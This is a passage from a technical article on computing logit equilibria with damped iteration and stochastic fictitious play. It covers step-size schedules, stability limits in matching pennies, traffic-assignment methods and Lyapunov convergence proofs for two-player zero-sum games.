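where s is the sum of the step sizes so far. The damped logit iteration has the same limit, since each of its steps is exactly α(L(x) − x). Its rest points are the profiles with L(z) = z, which are the logit equilibria.

The original model advances slowly in this equation's time. After t rounds it has covered 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t units, which is close to ln t + 0.58, so 10,000 rounds cover only 9.8 units, and the next unit takes another 17,000 rounds.

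The iteration only approximates the solution of the equation, because each step of size α moves in a straight line while the solution curves slightly. The solution's direction changes by an amount proportional to α during a step, so the error per step is proportional to α². One unit of time contains 1/α steps, so the total error over that unit is proportional to α, and halving the step size roughly halves it.

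Drawing actions adds a random error of size α at every step. These errors have different signs and partly cancel, so their sum over 1/α steps is typically of size α × √(1/α) = √α. This also vanishes as α shrinks, but more slowly.

Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the precise result for steps of 1/t. If the differential equation starts from the random process's current position, the largest gap between the two over any fixed length of time tends to zero with probability one as the process continues.

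This guarantee covers periods of fixed length, and small errors can still accumulate over an unlimited time. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single rest point. Every solution of the equation ends there, but noise can push a random process that follows the flow just past the rest point, and the flow then carries it around the circle again. This can happen infinitely often. Convergence of the equation is therefore not enough to prove convergence of the iteration, as *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) also points out. The usual remedy is a Lyapunov function. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) uses one that is smooth enough to limit the error from each discrete step.

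If α stays constant, the straight-line error never disappears. Matching pennies shows how much difference this makes.

### Matching pennies

Two players each choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match, and loses 1 if they don't. As in the coordination game, let x and y be the two players' probabilities of playing Heads minus their probabilities of playing Tails. Player 1's payoffs are the same as in that game and player 2's have the opposite sign, so the logit responses differ only by one minus sign:

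x′ = tanh(y/τ), y′ = −tanh(x/τ).

At an equilibrium, x′ = x and y′ = y. The first equation then requires x and y to have the same sign and the second requires opposite signs, so both must be zero. Uniform play is therefore the only logit equilibrium at every noise level.

The undamped iteration applies these two formulas repeatedly. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so one iteration takes (x, y) to approximately (y/τ, −x/τ). This rotates the point by a right angle and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by 1/τ. The eigenvalues of the linearized map are ±i/τ. If τ is below 1, the iteration spirals outwards.

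With damping, the point moves only a fraction α of the way. Let r be its distance from the equilibrium. The step shortens the part of the position that points away from the equilibrium to (1 − α)r, and adds a sideways movement of αr/τ at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, the new distance is

r × √((1 − α)² + α²/τ²).

The iteration converges locally if the square root is below 1. Expanding the square and dividing by α gives the condition

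α < 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

The limit on α is 0.4 at τ = 0.5 and about 0.0198 at τ = 0.1. The error shrinks fastest when α is half the limit. At τ = 0.5 the best α is 0.2, and the error halves about every 6 iterations. At τ = 0.1 the best α is about 0.0099, and the error halves about every 140 iterations.

The table shows three runs at τ = 0.5. In each, both players start by playing Heads with probability 0.6, so x = y = 0.2. Each cell gives x and then y.

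| Iteration | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 (undamped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.236, 0.084 | 0.308, −0.148 | 0.380, −0.380 |
| 2 | 0.222, −0.021 | −0.049, −0.388 | −0.641, −0.641 |
| 3 | 0.169, −0.100 | −0.410, −0.096 | −0.857, 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.096, −0.145 | −0.278, 0.367 | 0.937, 0.937 |
| 10 | −0.073, 0.048 | 0.119, 0.576 | −0.958, −0.958 |
| 20 | −0.013, −0.025 | −0.350, 0.427 | 0.958, 0.958 |

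With α = 0.2, the strategies spiral in towards uniform play. With α = 1, they settle into a four-step cycle, in which each player plays Heads with probability 0.979 twice in a row and then with probability 0.021 twice in a row. With α = 0.6, there is some damping, but not enough for the strategies to converge. They move outwards and then keep circling the equilibrium at a distance between 0.54 and 0.60.

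The logit dynamic spirals inwards at every noise level. The iteration can still move outwards because each step follows a straight line, which ends outside the curved path. At low noise, the sideways movement is fast compared with the inward movement, so the steps have to be very short.

### Undamped iteration in zero-sum games

The undamped iteration can fail to converge even in two-player zero-sum games, as matching pennies shows for every τ below 1. The logit dynamic converges in these games at any noise level, as does stochastic fictitious play with α_t = 1/t, for which Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence with probability one. Zero-sum games therefore also need shrinking or sufficiently small steps. In an appendix on computing equilibria, Mahlau and colleagues write that simply following the smoothed best responses leads to a fixed point in two-player zero-sum games but can cycle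 in other games, and they give this as the reason for shrinking the steps. The claim about zero-sum games is wrong for the undamped iteration, but the mistake doesn't affect their method because their program shrinks its steps.

One of their figures could add to the confusion. The game it labels matching pennies is actually the coordination game from the previous section, since both players earn 1 for matching and lose 1 otherwise. Undamped play can cycle even in this game. If the players start out leaning towards different actions, both switch at every step, and at τ = 0.5 they never coordinate.

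A zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium, but undamped iteration may not reach it, even if the players move in turn. Zhuang, Di and Wu (2018) studied this turn-by-turn iteration in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*. In their tennis example, the two players' payoffs always sum to 10, and the game has one logit equilibrium. When each player's payoffs are divided by that player's maximum, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a rationality of about 3.7.

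Their test applies to any game with two players and two actions each. Let g be the slope of player 1's logit response to player 2's probability, multiplied by the slope of player 2's response to player 1's, both measured at the equilibrium. Undamped iteration converges locally if |g| is below 1, whether the players move together or in turn. If g is negative, as it is when one player wants to match and the other does not, the argument from Pythagoras extends to the damped iteration with simultaneous moves and gives

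α < 2/(1 + |g|).

In matching pennies, |g| is 1/τ². For the Heads-and-Tails game with a top-left payoff of 9, the slopes at the equilibrium are 10p(1 − p)/τ and −2q(1 − q)/τ.

| τ | Largest stable α, matching pennies | Largest stable α, Heads-and-Tails game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.044 |

At τ = 1, the Heads-and-Tails game needs no damping at all. Undamped iteration stops converging there at a noise level of about 0.60.

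When the aim is only to compute an equilibrium, a smaller α removes this threshold. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023) gives the threshold an economic meaning. In its model, players start with zero precision and become more precise with experience until the undamped iteration stops being stable. The equilibrium at that point is the prediction. In the Heads-and-Tails game, the players would choose Heads with probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.22. This method avoids having to fit τ to data, but its prediction depends on the assumption that players jump all the way to their logit response. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would allow higher precision and bring the prediction closer to a Nash equilibrium.

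### Instability that appears late

Whether the iteration converges can depend on the step size α. In matching pennies at τ = 0.5, it converges with α = 0.2 but not with α = 0.6. This dependence is easy to miss. In the CyberCat Institute's experiments on random games with eight players and eight actions, the iteration converged at a noise level of 0.01 both with α = 0.1 and with no damping. The institute's post concludes that the step size is irrelevant if there is enough noise, which is correct above the contraction threshold but not in general. Random games with many players are unusually easy, because averaging over so many opponents' actions leaves only small payoff differences.

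At a noise level of 0.001 the iteration no longer converged. Reducing α sometimes produced a run that looked stable for hundreds of iterations and then suddenly broke down. Such a run probably passed close to an equilibrium that was only slightly unstable. In matching pennies at τ = 0.1, for example, α = 0.03 is above the limit of 0.0198, but the distance from the equilibrium grows by only 1.5% per iteration. A run that starts 0.000001 away needs about 760 iterations to get 0.1 away. Expected payoffs barely change during most of that time, so a plot of them looks flat. The residual also grows by 1.5% per iteration, and on a logarithmic scale its rise is visible long before the payoffs change noticeably.

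## Choosing the step sizes

A constant step size works if it is below the stability limit. Matching pennies has a simple formula for that limit, but in most games the limit depends on how steep the logit responses are at the equilibrium, which the user has not found yet. Most users therefore let the steps shrink, so that they eventually fall below any limit. Shrinking them quickly makes the process stable early, but the steps are soon too small to make much progress. If they shrink slowly, the process may overshoot for thousands of iterations before it becomes stable.

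### The two basic requirements

The steps must tend to zero, and their sum must be infinite.

If the steps do not tend to zero, they may stay above the limit forever, as in the matching pennies run that kept circling at α = 0.6. If the program doesn't sample actions, requiring the steps to tend to zero mainly helps users who don't know the limit.

If the step sizes have a finite sum, the iteration can stop short of the equilibrium. Each iteration keeps a fraction 1 − α_t of the old strategy, so after T iterations the starting strategy has weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)⋯(1 − α_T). For steps below 1, this product tends to zero only if the steps have an infinite sum. For example, the steps α_t = 1/(t + 1)² are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., which add up to about 0.645. The product then tends to 1/2, so half of the final strategy is still the starting strategy. In the Heads-and-Tails game, a run that starts from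 uniform play can therefore never raise player 1's probability of Heads above 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, but that probability is 0.894 at the logit equilibrium for τ = 1. The strategies still converge, because the steps shrink to zero, but the residual stays above 0.06.

When both requirements hold, the iteration follows the logit dynamic more and more closely, over an unlimited span of the dynamic's time. They do not guarantee that the dynamic itself converges, and if it cycles, the iteration cycles too, more and more slowly. A convergence proof therefore also needs a suitable property of the dynamic. *On the Convergence of the Method of Successive Averages for Calculating Equilibrium*, which concerns traffic models, assumes a Lyapunov function, an objective function that falls along the continuous dynamic wherever traffic is out of equilibrium. Under that assumption, its convergence theorem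 shows that shrinking steps lead to the equilibrium and a fixed step leads close to it.

Mahlau and colleagues list the same two requirements, but they write that Robbins and Monro proved in 1951 that stochastic fictitious play converges when the steps meet them. Robbins and Monro's theorem is about finding the root of a function from noisy measurements, and it predates stochastic fictitious play by about four decades. It also requires a third condition on the steps and an assumption about the function that serves the same purpose as a Lyapunov function.

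### The extra condition for sampled actions

The third condition matters only if the program draws actions at random. A draw with step size α adds a random error whose variance is proportional to α². Errors from different rounds are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If the steps are square-summable, meaning that the sum of their squares is finite, the total variance of the remaining errors tends to zero as the run continues, and the noise eventually becomes too weak to push the strategies away again.

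In 1999 Michel Benaïm showed that when the noise is bounded, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the sum of exp(−c/α_t) is finite for every positive c. The noise is bounded here because each draw is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The condition suffices because the noise only has to be small over each unit of the equation's time. One unit contains about 1/α draws, and the probability that bounded errors add up to a large deviation over that many draws is roughly exp(−c/α). If these probabilities have a finite sum, large deviations eventually stop happening. Any schedule that shrinks faster than 1/ln t satisfies the condition.

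With a constant step, the noise never dies out, so the players' beliefs keep moving at random around a stable equilibrium. *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Williams, 2018) compares this case with steps of 1/t, under which the beliefs typically converge with probability one. In a game with several equilibria and a constant step, an unlikely series of draws occasionally carries the players from one equilibrium to another. If the game is symmetric with two actions per player and the step is small, they spend most of their time near the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose action is the better choice against an opponent who plays both actions equally often.

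This makes constant steps a poor way to compute an equilibrium from sampled actions. They may still suit a simulation of how people learn, because they give recent rounds more weight than old ones, which is sensible if the opponent is also learning. Williams notes that estimates from laboratory data point to fairly large constant steps.

### Schedules from traffic assignment

Traffic planners developed or tested most of the common schedules. They know how many drivers want to travel between each pair of places, and they want to predict how many will take each route, given that travel times rise with traffic. If drivers choose routes by the logit formula, the prediction is a logit equilibrium, which planners call a stochastic user equilibrium. Their standard way to compute it is the damped logit iteration, which they call the "method of successive averages". *Spectral analysis of the logit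 mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium* (Bagchi and Boyles, 2026) describes this method as popular for its simplicity but slow with the usual step sizes of 1/t.

With those steps, each new strategy is the plain average of all the logit responses so far. This explains the slowness. After 10,000 iterations, half of the average still consists of the first 5,000 responses, which the program computed when the strategies were further from equilibrium. The alternatives forget early responses faster:

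- **Polyak's steps** are t^(−2/3), which Mahlau and colleagues take from a 1990 paper by Boris Polyak. The first 5,000 responses have a combined weight of about two millionths after 10,000 iterations.
- **Nagurney and Zhang's steps**, from their 1996 book on variational inequalities, are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and so on, with each fraction 1/k repeated k times. Every block of equal steps adds exactly 1 to the sum. After t iterations the step is about 1/√(2t).
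- **The self-regulating average**, which Liu, He and He proposed in 2009, adapts to the run. The step is 1/β, where β starts at 1. After each iteration the program adds a small increment γ < 1 to β if the residual has fallen, and a large increment Γ > 1 if it has not. If both increments were 1, the steps would be 1/t.

| Schedule | Sum of the first 10,000 steps | Square-summable | Typical error with sampled actions |
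|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 9.8 | yes | 0.005 |
| t^(−2/3) | 62 | yes | 0.016 |
| Nagurney and Zhang | 141 | no | 0.030 |

The sum of the steps is the time covered in the logit dynamic, so Nagurney and Zhang's schedule covers more than fourteen times as much time as 1/t in the same number of iterations. It isn't square-summable, because block k contributes k × 1/k² = 1/k to the sum of squares, and the sum of 1/k diverges. It does meet Benaïm's condition, because block k contributes k × exp(−ck) to his sum, and these terms have a finite total.

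Larger steps add noise when the program draws actions. The last column gives the standard deviation of a player's frequency of Heads in matching pennies at τ = 0.5, after 10,000 rounds. When the steps shrink slowly, the noise settles where each step removes as much error as it adds, at a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √(α/2). The best schedule for sampled actions is therefore 1/t, which covers the least time. A constant step of 0.01 leaves an error of about 0.036 however long the run lasts. Polyak's remedy was to take larger steps and average all the strategies along the way, which removes much of the extra noise.

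For the self-regulating average, the increments γ and Γ determine the range of possible sums of the steps. With γ = 0.3 and Γ = 1.8, the values Mahlau and colleagues used in their experiments, the first 10,000 steps add up to 27.2 if the residual falls every time and to 6.1 if it never falls. The rule can make the steps larger than 1/t by a constant factor, but they still shrink in proportion to 1/t.

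That factor can save a lot of work if high accuracy is unnecessary. In *A Cell-based Model for Multi-class Doubly Stochastic Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Szeto, Jiang and Sumalee tried 30 combinations of the increments on a small road network with random capacities. The iteration took 176 rounds on average to reach their tolerance with steps of 1/t, and 16 with γ = 0.2 and Γ = 1. Of the other 29 combinations, 24 took fewer rounds than 1/t. The remaining five had γ = 1 and Γ above 1, so their steps could shrink faster than 1/t but never more slowly, and the slowest took 356 rounds. In this network the steps of 1/t were too small most of the time, but large steps do much more harm in other games.

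### Early stability against later speed

Matching pennies at τ = 0.1 is one of those games, with a stability limit of about 0.0198. The steps 1/t fall below this limit at iteration 51, Polyak's at iteration 359, and Nagurney and Zhang's at iteration 1,276. Until then, each step pushes a nearby strategy profile away from the equilibrium.

After that point the order reverses. Recall that a step of size α multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − α)² + α²/τ²). For small α, the logarithm of this factor is approximately

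−α + ½(1/τ² − 1)α².

The first term is the logit dynamic's progress. The second is the error from moving in a straight line, and its coefficient is 49.5 at τ = 0.1. Adding up the logarithms shows how much of the distance is left. The table below gives distances as fractions of the distance when the schedule became stable.

| Schedule | Stable from iteration | Distance left after 1,000 iterations | Distance left after 10,000 iterations |
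|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 51 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| Self-regulating (γ = 0.3, Γ = 1.8) | between 29 and 167 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| t^(−2/3) | 359 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Nagurney and Zhang | 1,276 | not yet stable | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Constant 0.0099 | 1 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

With steps of 1/t, the distance eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so each additional correct digit takes ten times as many iterations as the one before. With the self-regulating average, the distance shrinks faster, in proportion to t^(−1/γ), or about t^(−3.3). With the other two shrinking schedules, it falls faster than any power of t.

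Nagurney and Zhang's schedule overtakes Polyak's only after about 6,000 iterations, when both have reduced the distance to a few billionths. Someone who needs six correct digits in this game would probably finish sooner with Polyak's steps. The best constant step beats every schedule because it wastes no iterations on steps above the limit and never becomes too small, but using it requires knowing the limit.

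The comparison also depends heavily on the noise level. At τ = 0.5 the limit is 0.4. All three fixed schedules get below it by iteration 4, so nothing offsets the advantage of larger steps. At τ = 0.01 the limit is about 0.0002. The steps 1/t reach it after 5,001 iterations, Polyak's after about 354,000, and Nagurney and Zhang's after 12.5 million. In general, if the limit is 1/k, the three schedules need about k, k^1.5 and k²/2 iterations to become stable.

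### The Albatross experiment

Mahlau and colleagues tested the four shrinking schedules because Albatross solves too many small games for anyone to tune the step size for each one. At each move of a training game, the program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and a neural network estimates how good each resulting position is for every player. Albatross treats the choice of moves at a position as a normal-form game whose payoffs are the estimates for the positions that can follow. It computes the game's logit equilibrium, passes the expected payoffs back to the previous position, and repeats this until it reaches the current position. The strategies and payoffs at that position become training targets for the network. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, two players have six actions each, so every position has 36 successors. A search two moves deep would solve 37 games per move,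 or 14,800 over an episode of 400 moves.

A logit equilibrium also makes a steadier training target than a Nash equilibrium. Mahlau and colleagues compared the two for one Battlesnake position as a network trained. As the network's payoff estimates changed, the probability of moving up kept jumping between 0 and 1 in the Nash equilibrium but varied much less in the logit equilibrium.

The test of the schedules used 100,000 random games with two players and six actions each, with the rationality λ drawn at random between 0 and 10. Repeat tests used fully cooperative games, in which both players receive the same payoff, and zero-sum games. Nagurney and Zhang's schedule did best in all the experiments.

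*Computing Logit Equilibria by Stochastic Fictitious Play* reports two errors for different numbers of iterations. The policy error is the residual. The paper describes it as the difference between two successive strategies, but the formula leaves out the factor α, so schedules with small steps gain no unfair advantage. A small policy error means the strategies are close to consistent with one another. It doesn't show which equilibrium they are near, and in a cooperative game two schedules may end up at different equilibria.

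The value error compares expected payoffs with those of a reference solution. It matters more directly for Albatross, which passes expected payoffs back through the search. Mahlau and colleagues measured the value error only in zero-sum games, which have just one logit equilibrium, so the reference is unambiguous. They computed the reference with ten million iterations of 1/t, the slowest of the fixed schedules, so they could not detect errors smaller than the reference's own.

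The result is good evidence for games of this size and noise level, but it doesn't settle which schedule to use for noise levels below 0.1, which the test did not cover. The reported errors are also averages over all the games, so the schedule with the lowest average error could still do badly in a few of them. The matching pennies figures suggest that it does, particularly if the program stops after a few hundred iterations.

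### The self-regulating rule in print

The Albatross paper's printed formula for the self-regulating average has its two increments reversed, so anyone who copies it should swap them. Mahlau and colleagues write that the rule shrinks the steps faster when the run is diverging and more slowly when it is converging, but their formula adds the small increment γ when the residual rises or stays the same, and the large increment Γ when it falls. Szeto and colleagues' description of Liu, He and He's rule matches the text, not the formula, because the step is larger than under 1/t if the residual has fallen and smaller otherwise.

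The error would make a large difference in practice. In a run that converges steadily, the printed formula would add 1.8 to β at each iteration, so the steps would be close to 1/(1.8t). In matching pennies, the distance would shrink only in proportion to t^(−0.56), and each additional correct digit would take about 63 times as many iterations as the one before, compared with twice as many under the intended rule. A run that was overshooting would keep taking large steps.

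The paper's description doesn't match its formula, so it is unclear which version the experiment used. The solvers' C++ code is in ymahlau's public repository *Albatross*, and anyone who reuses the self-regulating option should check there which increment goes with a falling residual. If the experiment used the printed version, it did not test Liu, He and He's method fairly. Nagurney and Zhang's schedule would probably still do better in long runs, since it covers 141 units of time in 10,000 iterations, while even the correct self-regulating rule covers at most 27.2.

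### Switching to a constant step

Since a suitable constant step is faster than any of the shrinking schedules, it makes sense to let the steps shrink until they are stable and then hold them there. Bagchi and Boyles worked out how to do this for traffic. They first showed that a constant step s is safe near the equilibrium if

s < 2/(2 + μ),

where μ measures how strongly the logit responses push back against a change in traffic. It is at most the drivers' rationality, times the largest number of drivers between any two places, times the norm of the matrix that describes how travel times react to traffic.

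If too many drivers take a route, it becomes slower and the logit response shifts some of them to other routes. Close to equilibrium, any error is a sum of parts, each of which is multiplied in every iteration by a factor 1 − s − sm, with m between 0 and μ. If s is below the bound, this factor lies between −(1 − s) and 1 − s, so every part shrinks by at least the fraction s per iteration. With s = 0.1, the error falls by at least 10% per iteration, and each additional correct digit takes at most 22 iterations.

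Much larger steps are safe in this kind of game than in matching pennies, because the parts of the error may change sign but do not rotate. When the noise is low, the safe step is roughly proportional to τ, rather than to τ² as in matching pennies. Bagchi and Boyles also found that steps much larger than their computable bound worked on real road networks.

To avoid having to calculate the bound at all, they use the following rule:

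1. Use steps of 1/t for a chosen number of iterations, I.
2. Hold the step constant at 1/I.
3. Keep the last three values of the residual, or of another measure of the distance from equilibrium. If the newest is not at least 1% below the oldest, reset the step to 1 divided by the current iteration number and hold it there.

If the constant step is too large, the residual stops falling and the rule reduces the step. Bagchi and Boyles proved that the rule converges from any starting point in their traffic model. The proof does not extend to games in general, but the rule is easy to add to the loop in the previous section because that loop already computes the residual.

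The 1% threshold may need adjusting. In matching pennies at τ = 0.1, switching at iteration 100 would hold the step at 0.01, almost exactly the best constant value. But even the best value reduces the residual by only 0.99% over two iterations. The rule would wrongly count this as a failure and keep resetting the step, which would bring back the slow progress of 1/t. Comparing residuals 100 iterations apart avoids this, because the best step reduces the residual by 39% over that many.

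A program can also choose every step by trial. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, do this for fictitious play with exact best responses in zero-sum games, picking the step that minimizes the Nash gap. They need a positive lower limit on the step, because the best step can be zero before the players reach equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with Rock, the first step moves them two-thirds of the way to Paper. Paper and Scissors are then equally good responses, and if the program breaks the tie in favour of Paper, no further step towards Paper reduces the gap, so the run is stuck.

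For the damped logit iteration, one could instead pick the step that minimises the residual. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies at τ = 0.1, this would find the best constant step, 0.0099, without knowing the limit. But each trial step takes about as much computation as a full iteration, and Markakis and Santorinaios's convergence proof does not cover logit responses.

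## Zero-sum games: why it converges and how fast

Shrinking steps make the iteration follow the logit dynamic, which helps only if the dynamic converges. In two-player zero-sum games, it converges from every starting point and at every noise level. A single Lyapunov function proves this, shows that the logit equilibrium is unique, and gives a rate of convergence.

### The Lyapunov function

Let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, and let the matrix A contain player 1's payoffs, with player 1's actions as rows. The expected payoff vectors are u = Ay for player 1 and w = −Aᵀx for player 2. The players' expected payoffs, x·u and y·w, sum to zero.

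Write G(u) for the highest value of expected payoff plus τ times entropy that a player can reach when the actions pay u. The logit response reaches this maximum, and substituting its formula gives

G(u) = τ ln Σᵢ exp(uᵢ/τ).

The Lyapunov function adds up both players' best smoothed payoffs and subtracts τ times the entropy of their current strategies:

V = G(u) − τH(x) + G(w) − τH(y).

It is easier to interpret in another form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two strategies, KL(x‖a) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/aᵢ), measures how much they differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. Let a be player 1's logit response to u and b player 2's logit response to w. Then ln aᵢ = (uᵢ − G(u))/τ, so

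τ KL(x‖a) = G(u) − τH(x) − x·u.

The right-hand side is the smoothed payoff that player 1 gives up by playing x instead of a. Adding the same equation for player 2 removes the average payoffs, because they sum to zero, and leaves

V = τ [KL(x‖a) + KL(y‖b)].

V is therefore zero exactly when both players play their logit responses, which is the definition of a logit equilibrium, and positive everywhere else.

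V is also strictly convex. G is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in the payoffs, and it stays convex as a function of the opponent's strategy because the payoffs are linear in that strategy. The terms −τH(x) and −τH(y) are strictly convex. If there were two logit equilibria, V would be zero at both and negative halfway between them, but V is never negative. So a two-player zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium at any noise level.

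### Why it falls along the logit dynamic

Under the logit dynamic, x moves at the rate a − x and y at the rate b − y.

1. If the payoffs u change at the rate v, then G(u) changes at the rate a·v. The logit response also changes, but it was already at the maximum, so this has no first-order effect. The sum G(u) + G(w) therefore changes at the rate a·A(b − y) − b·Aᵀ(a − x). The terms a·Ab and b·Aᵀa are the same number and cancel, which leaves −a·u − b·w.
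2. Since a reaches the maximum in the definition of G(u), a·u = G(u) − τH(a). Likewise b·w = G(w) − τH(b). The rate in step 1 is therefore −G(u) − G(w) + τH(a) + τH(b).
3. The function −τH is convex, and x moves towards a. A convex function's slope towards a point is never more than the difference between its values there and here, so −τH(x) changes at a rate of at most τH(x) − τH(a). The same holds for y and b.
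4. In the sum of these rates, H(a) and H(b) cancel, and what remains is exactly −V.

V therefore falls at a rate of at least V, and after s units of the dynamic's time

V(s) ≤ e^(−s) V(0).

With payoffs between −1 and 1, V is at most 2 when both players start from uniform play.

Near the equilibrium, V falls at twice the rate given by the inequality in step 3, because that inequality discards τ KL(a‖x), which almost equals τ KL(x‖a) when x is close to a. In this region V is proportional to the square of the distance from the equilibrium, so the distance shrinks like e^(−s).

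V also bounds how far the strategies are from equilibrium. The curvature of the entropy term implies that no action's probability differs from its equilibrium value by more than √(V/(2τ)). At τ = 0.1, for example, V = 0.00002 puts every probability within 0.01. Starting from uniform play, the dynamic reaches this V in at most 11.5 units of time, which is about 56,000 iterations with steps of 1/t.

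The proof is for the continuous dynamic, and in discrete time a long step can increase V. In the matching pennies runs at τ = 0.5, V starts at 0.098. One step with α = 0.2 lowers it to 0.077, while one step with α = 0.6 raises it to 0.141.

### Sampled actions and other kinds of noise

Hofbauer and Sandholm used this function, with its sign reversed, to prove convergence when the players draw their actions at random. By part (ii) of their Theorem 6.1, the frequencies of play in every two-player zero-sum game converge with probability one to the unique equilibrium, whatever actions the players start with. The players' choice probabilities converge too, because they vary continuously with the frequencies. Earlier proofs had covered only games with two actions per player.

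The proof has to rule out noise repeatedly pushing the process past a rest point, as in the circle example, and it does so using chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if, however small δ > 0 is, a path starting there can return to it by alternately following the dynamic for at least one unit of time and jumping a distance of at most δ. Stochastic fictitious play can approach only chain recurrent points in the long run.

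In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium is the only chain recurrent point, unlike on the circle, where every point is chain recurrent. Suppose a path starts where V has a positive value v. One unit of time reduces V to at most 0.37v, and a small enough jump adds less than 0.1v. The next stretch therefore starts below 0.47v and ends lower still, so the path cannot return to its starting point.

The argument applies to any response that maximises expected payoff minus a strictly convex cost. For the logit response, this cost is −τH. For other payoff shocks, such a cost exists under the conditions of Hofbauer and Sandholm's Theorem 2.1.

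The cost comes from a symmetry in how the choice probabilities respond to payoffs. If the payoff of action j rises slightly, some shocks that used to make action i the best choice now make j the best. The probability that moves from i to j depends on how likely the two are to be nearly tied for best, and raising the payoff of i by the same amount moves the same probability the other way. The matrix of derivatives of the choice probabilities with respect to payoffs is therefore symmetric, so the choice probabilities are the gradient of some function W(u). This function is the expected payoff of the best action, including its shock, and it is convex. The cost of a strategy y is the Legendre transform of W, which is the largest value of y·u − W(u) over all payoff vectors u.

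The four steps above still work with this cost in place of −τH. Normally distributed shocks, for example, also lead to convergence, although their choice probabilities have no simple formula.

### Games that are not quite zero-sum

Because Theorem 2.1 allows many kinds of shocks, the result also covers some games whose payoffs don't sum to zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that convergence still holds after multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on that player's own action. Either change has the same effect as a change in the player's shocks. Adding an amount that depends only on the opponents' actions doesn't change the player's responses.

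The Heads-and-Tails game qualifies. Divide player 1's payoffs by 5, and the two players' payoffs add up to:

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 1.8 | 1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | 1 | 0.2 |

Each total is the sum of a number for player 1's action (0.8 for Heads, 0 for Tails) and a number for player 2's action (1 for Heads, 0.2 for Tails). Subtracting each player's own number from their payoffs leaves a zero-sum game. The logit dynamic therefore converges in the Heads-and-Tails game at every noise level. It also converges at every noise level in any two-player, two-action game where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch.

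The proof also works for polymatrix games, the network games in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours, provided that all the players' payoffs always sum to zero. The terms in the proof still cancel because the total payoff is zero both at the current strategies and at the logit responses to them. Faizal and colleagues extend their analysis to these games in the newest version of their paper.

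With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee convergence. Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a third player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The first two players behave exactly as before, so if they cycled in the original game, they still cycle.

### A safe constant step

In two-player zero-sum games, a user can calculate a safe constant step from the noise level and the payoff range, without knowing the equilibrium.

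In matching pennies, the logit response moved strategies at a right angle to their displacement from the equilibrium. The same is true near the equilibrium of every two-player zero-sum game if we measure distance suitably. Let d and e be small displacements of the two strategies from their equilibrium values x\* and y\*. Define the distance r by

r² = Σᵢ dᵢ²/xᵢ\* + Σⱼ eⱼ²/yⱼ\*,

which gives more weight to changes in rarely played actions. Player 1's payoffs change by v = Ae, so player 1's logit response changes by xᵢ\*(vᵢ − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the average change. To find the angle between this movement and the displacement d, multiply the two action by action, divide by xᵢ\*, and add up the results. The total is d·Ae/τ, because the entries of d sum to zero and v̄ drops out. The corresponding total for player 2 is −e·Aᵀd/τ. The two cancel, so the angle is a right angle.

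Pythagoras then gives the same kind of formula as before. One step of size α changes the distance from r to at most

r × √((1 − α)² + α²g²),

where g is the largest factor by which the logit responses can stretch a displacement. With payoffs between −1 and 1, g is at most 1/τ. This is because the absolute values of the entries of e sum to at most the length of e, so no payoff of player 1 changes by more than that, and the size of player 1's movement is the standard deviation of these changes divided by τ. The same applies to player 2.

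Matching pennies has g = 1/τ, so it is the worst case. Any α below 2τ²/(1 + τ²) is locally stable in every two-player zero-sum game with payoffs in this range, however many actions the players have. For other payoffs, the same formula holds with τ replaced by 2τ divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

As in matching pennies, half the limit is a sensible constant step. The argument covers only small displacements, so a user who starts far from the equilibrium may prefer to shrink the steps to this value first. The formula also shows that with steps of 1/t, the distance to the equilibrium is eventually at most a constant multiple of 1/t in all these games.

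### How many iterations a small Nash gap takes

Convergence proofs of this kind don't show how long a run needs to be. Faizal and colleagues give explicit bounds for two-player zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Let n be the larger of the two players' action counts.

V itself is awkward for counting discrete steps. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so there is no overall limit on the error that a single step can cause. They therefore leave out the entropy of current play and use

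W = G(u) + G(w).

In a zero-sum game, the Nash gap is the highest entry of u plus the highest entry of w. W is at least as large as the Nash gap and exceeds it by at most 2τ ln n, so an upper bound on W also bounds the Nash gap. The change in W at each iteration satisfies the drift inequality

W_{t+1} ≤ (1 − α_t) W_t + 2n²α_t²/τ + 2α_t τ ln n.

The first term on the right is the progress of the logit dynamic. The second is the error from moving in a straight line, and the third is there because noisy players don't reach a Nash equilibrium. Applying the inequality T times with a constant step gives

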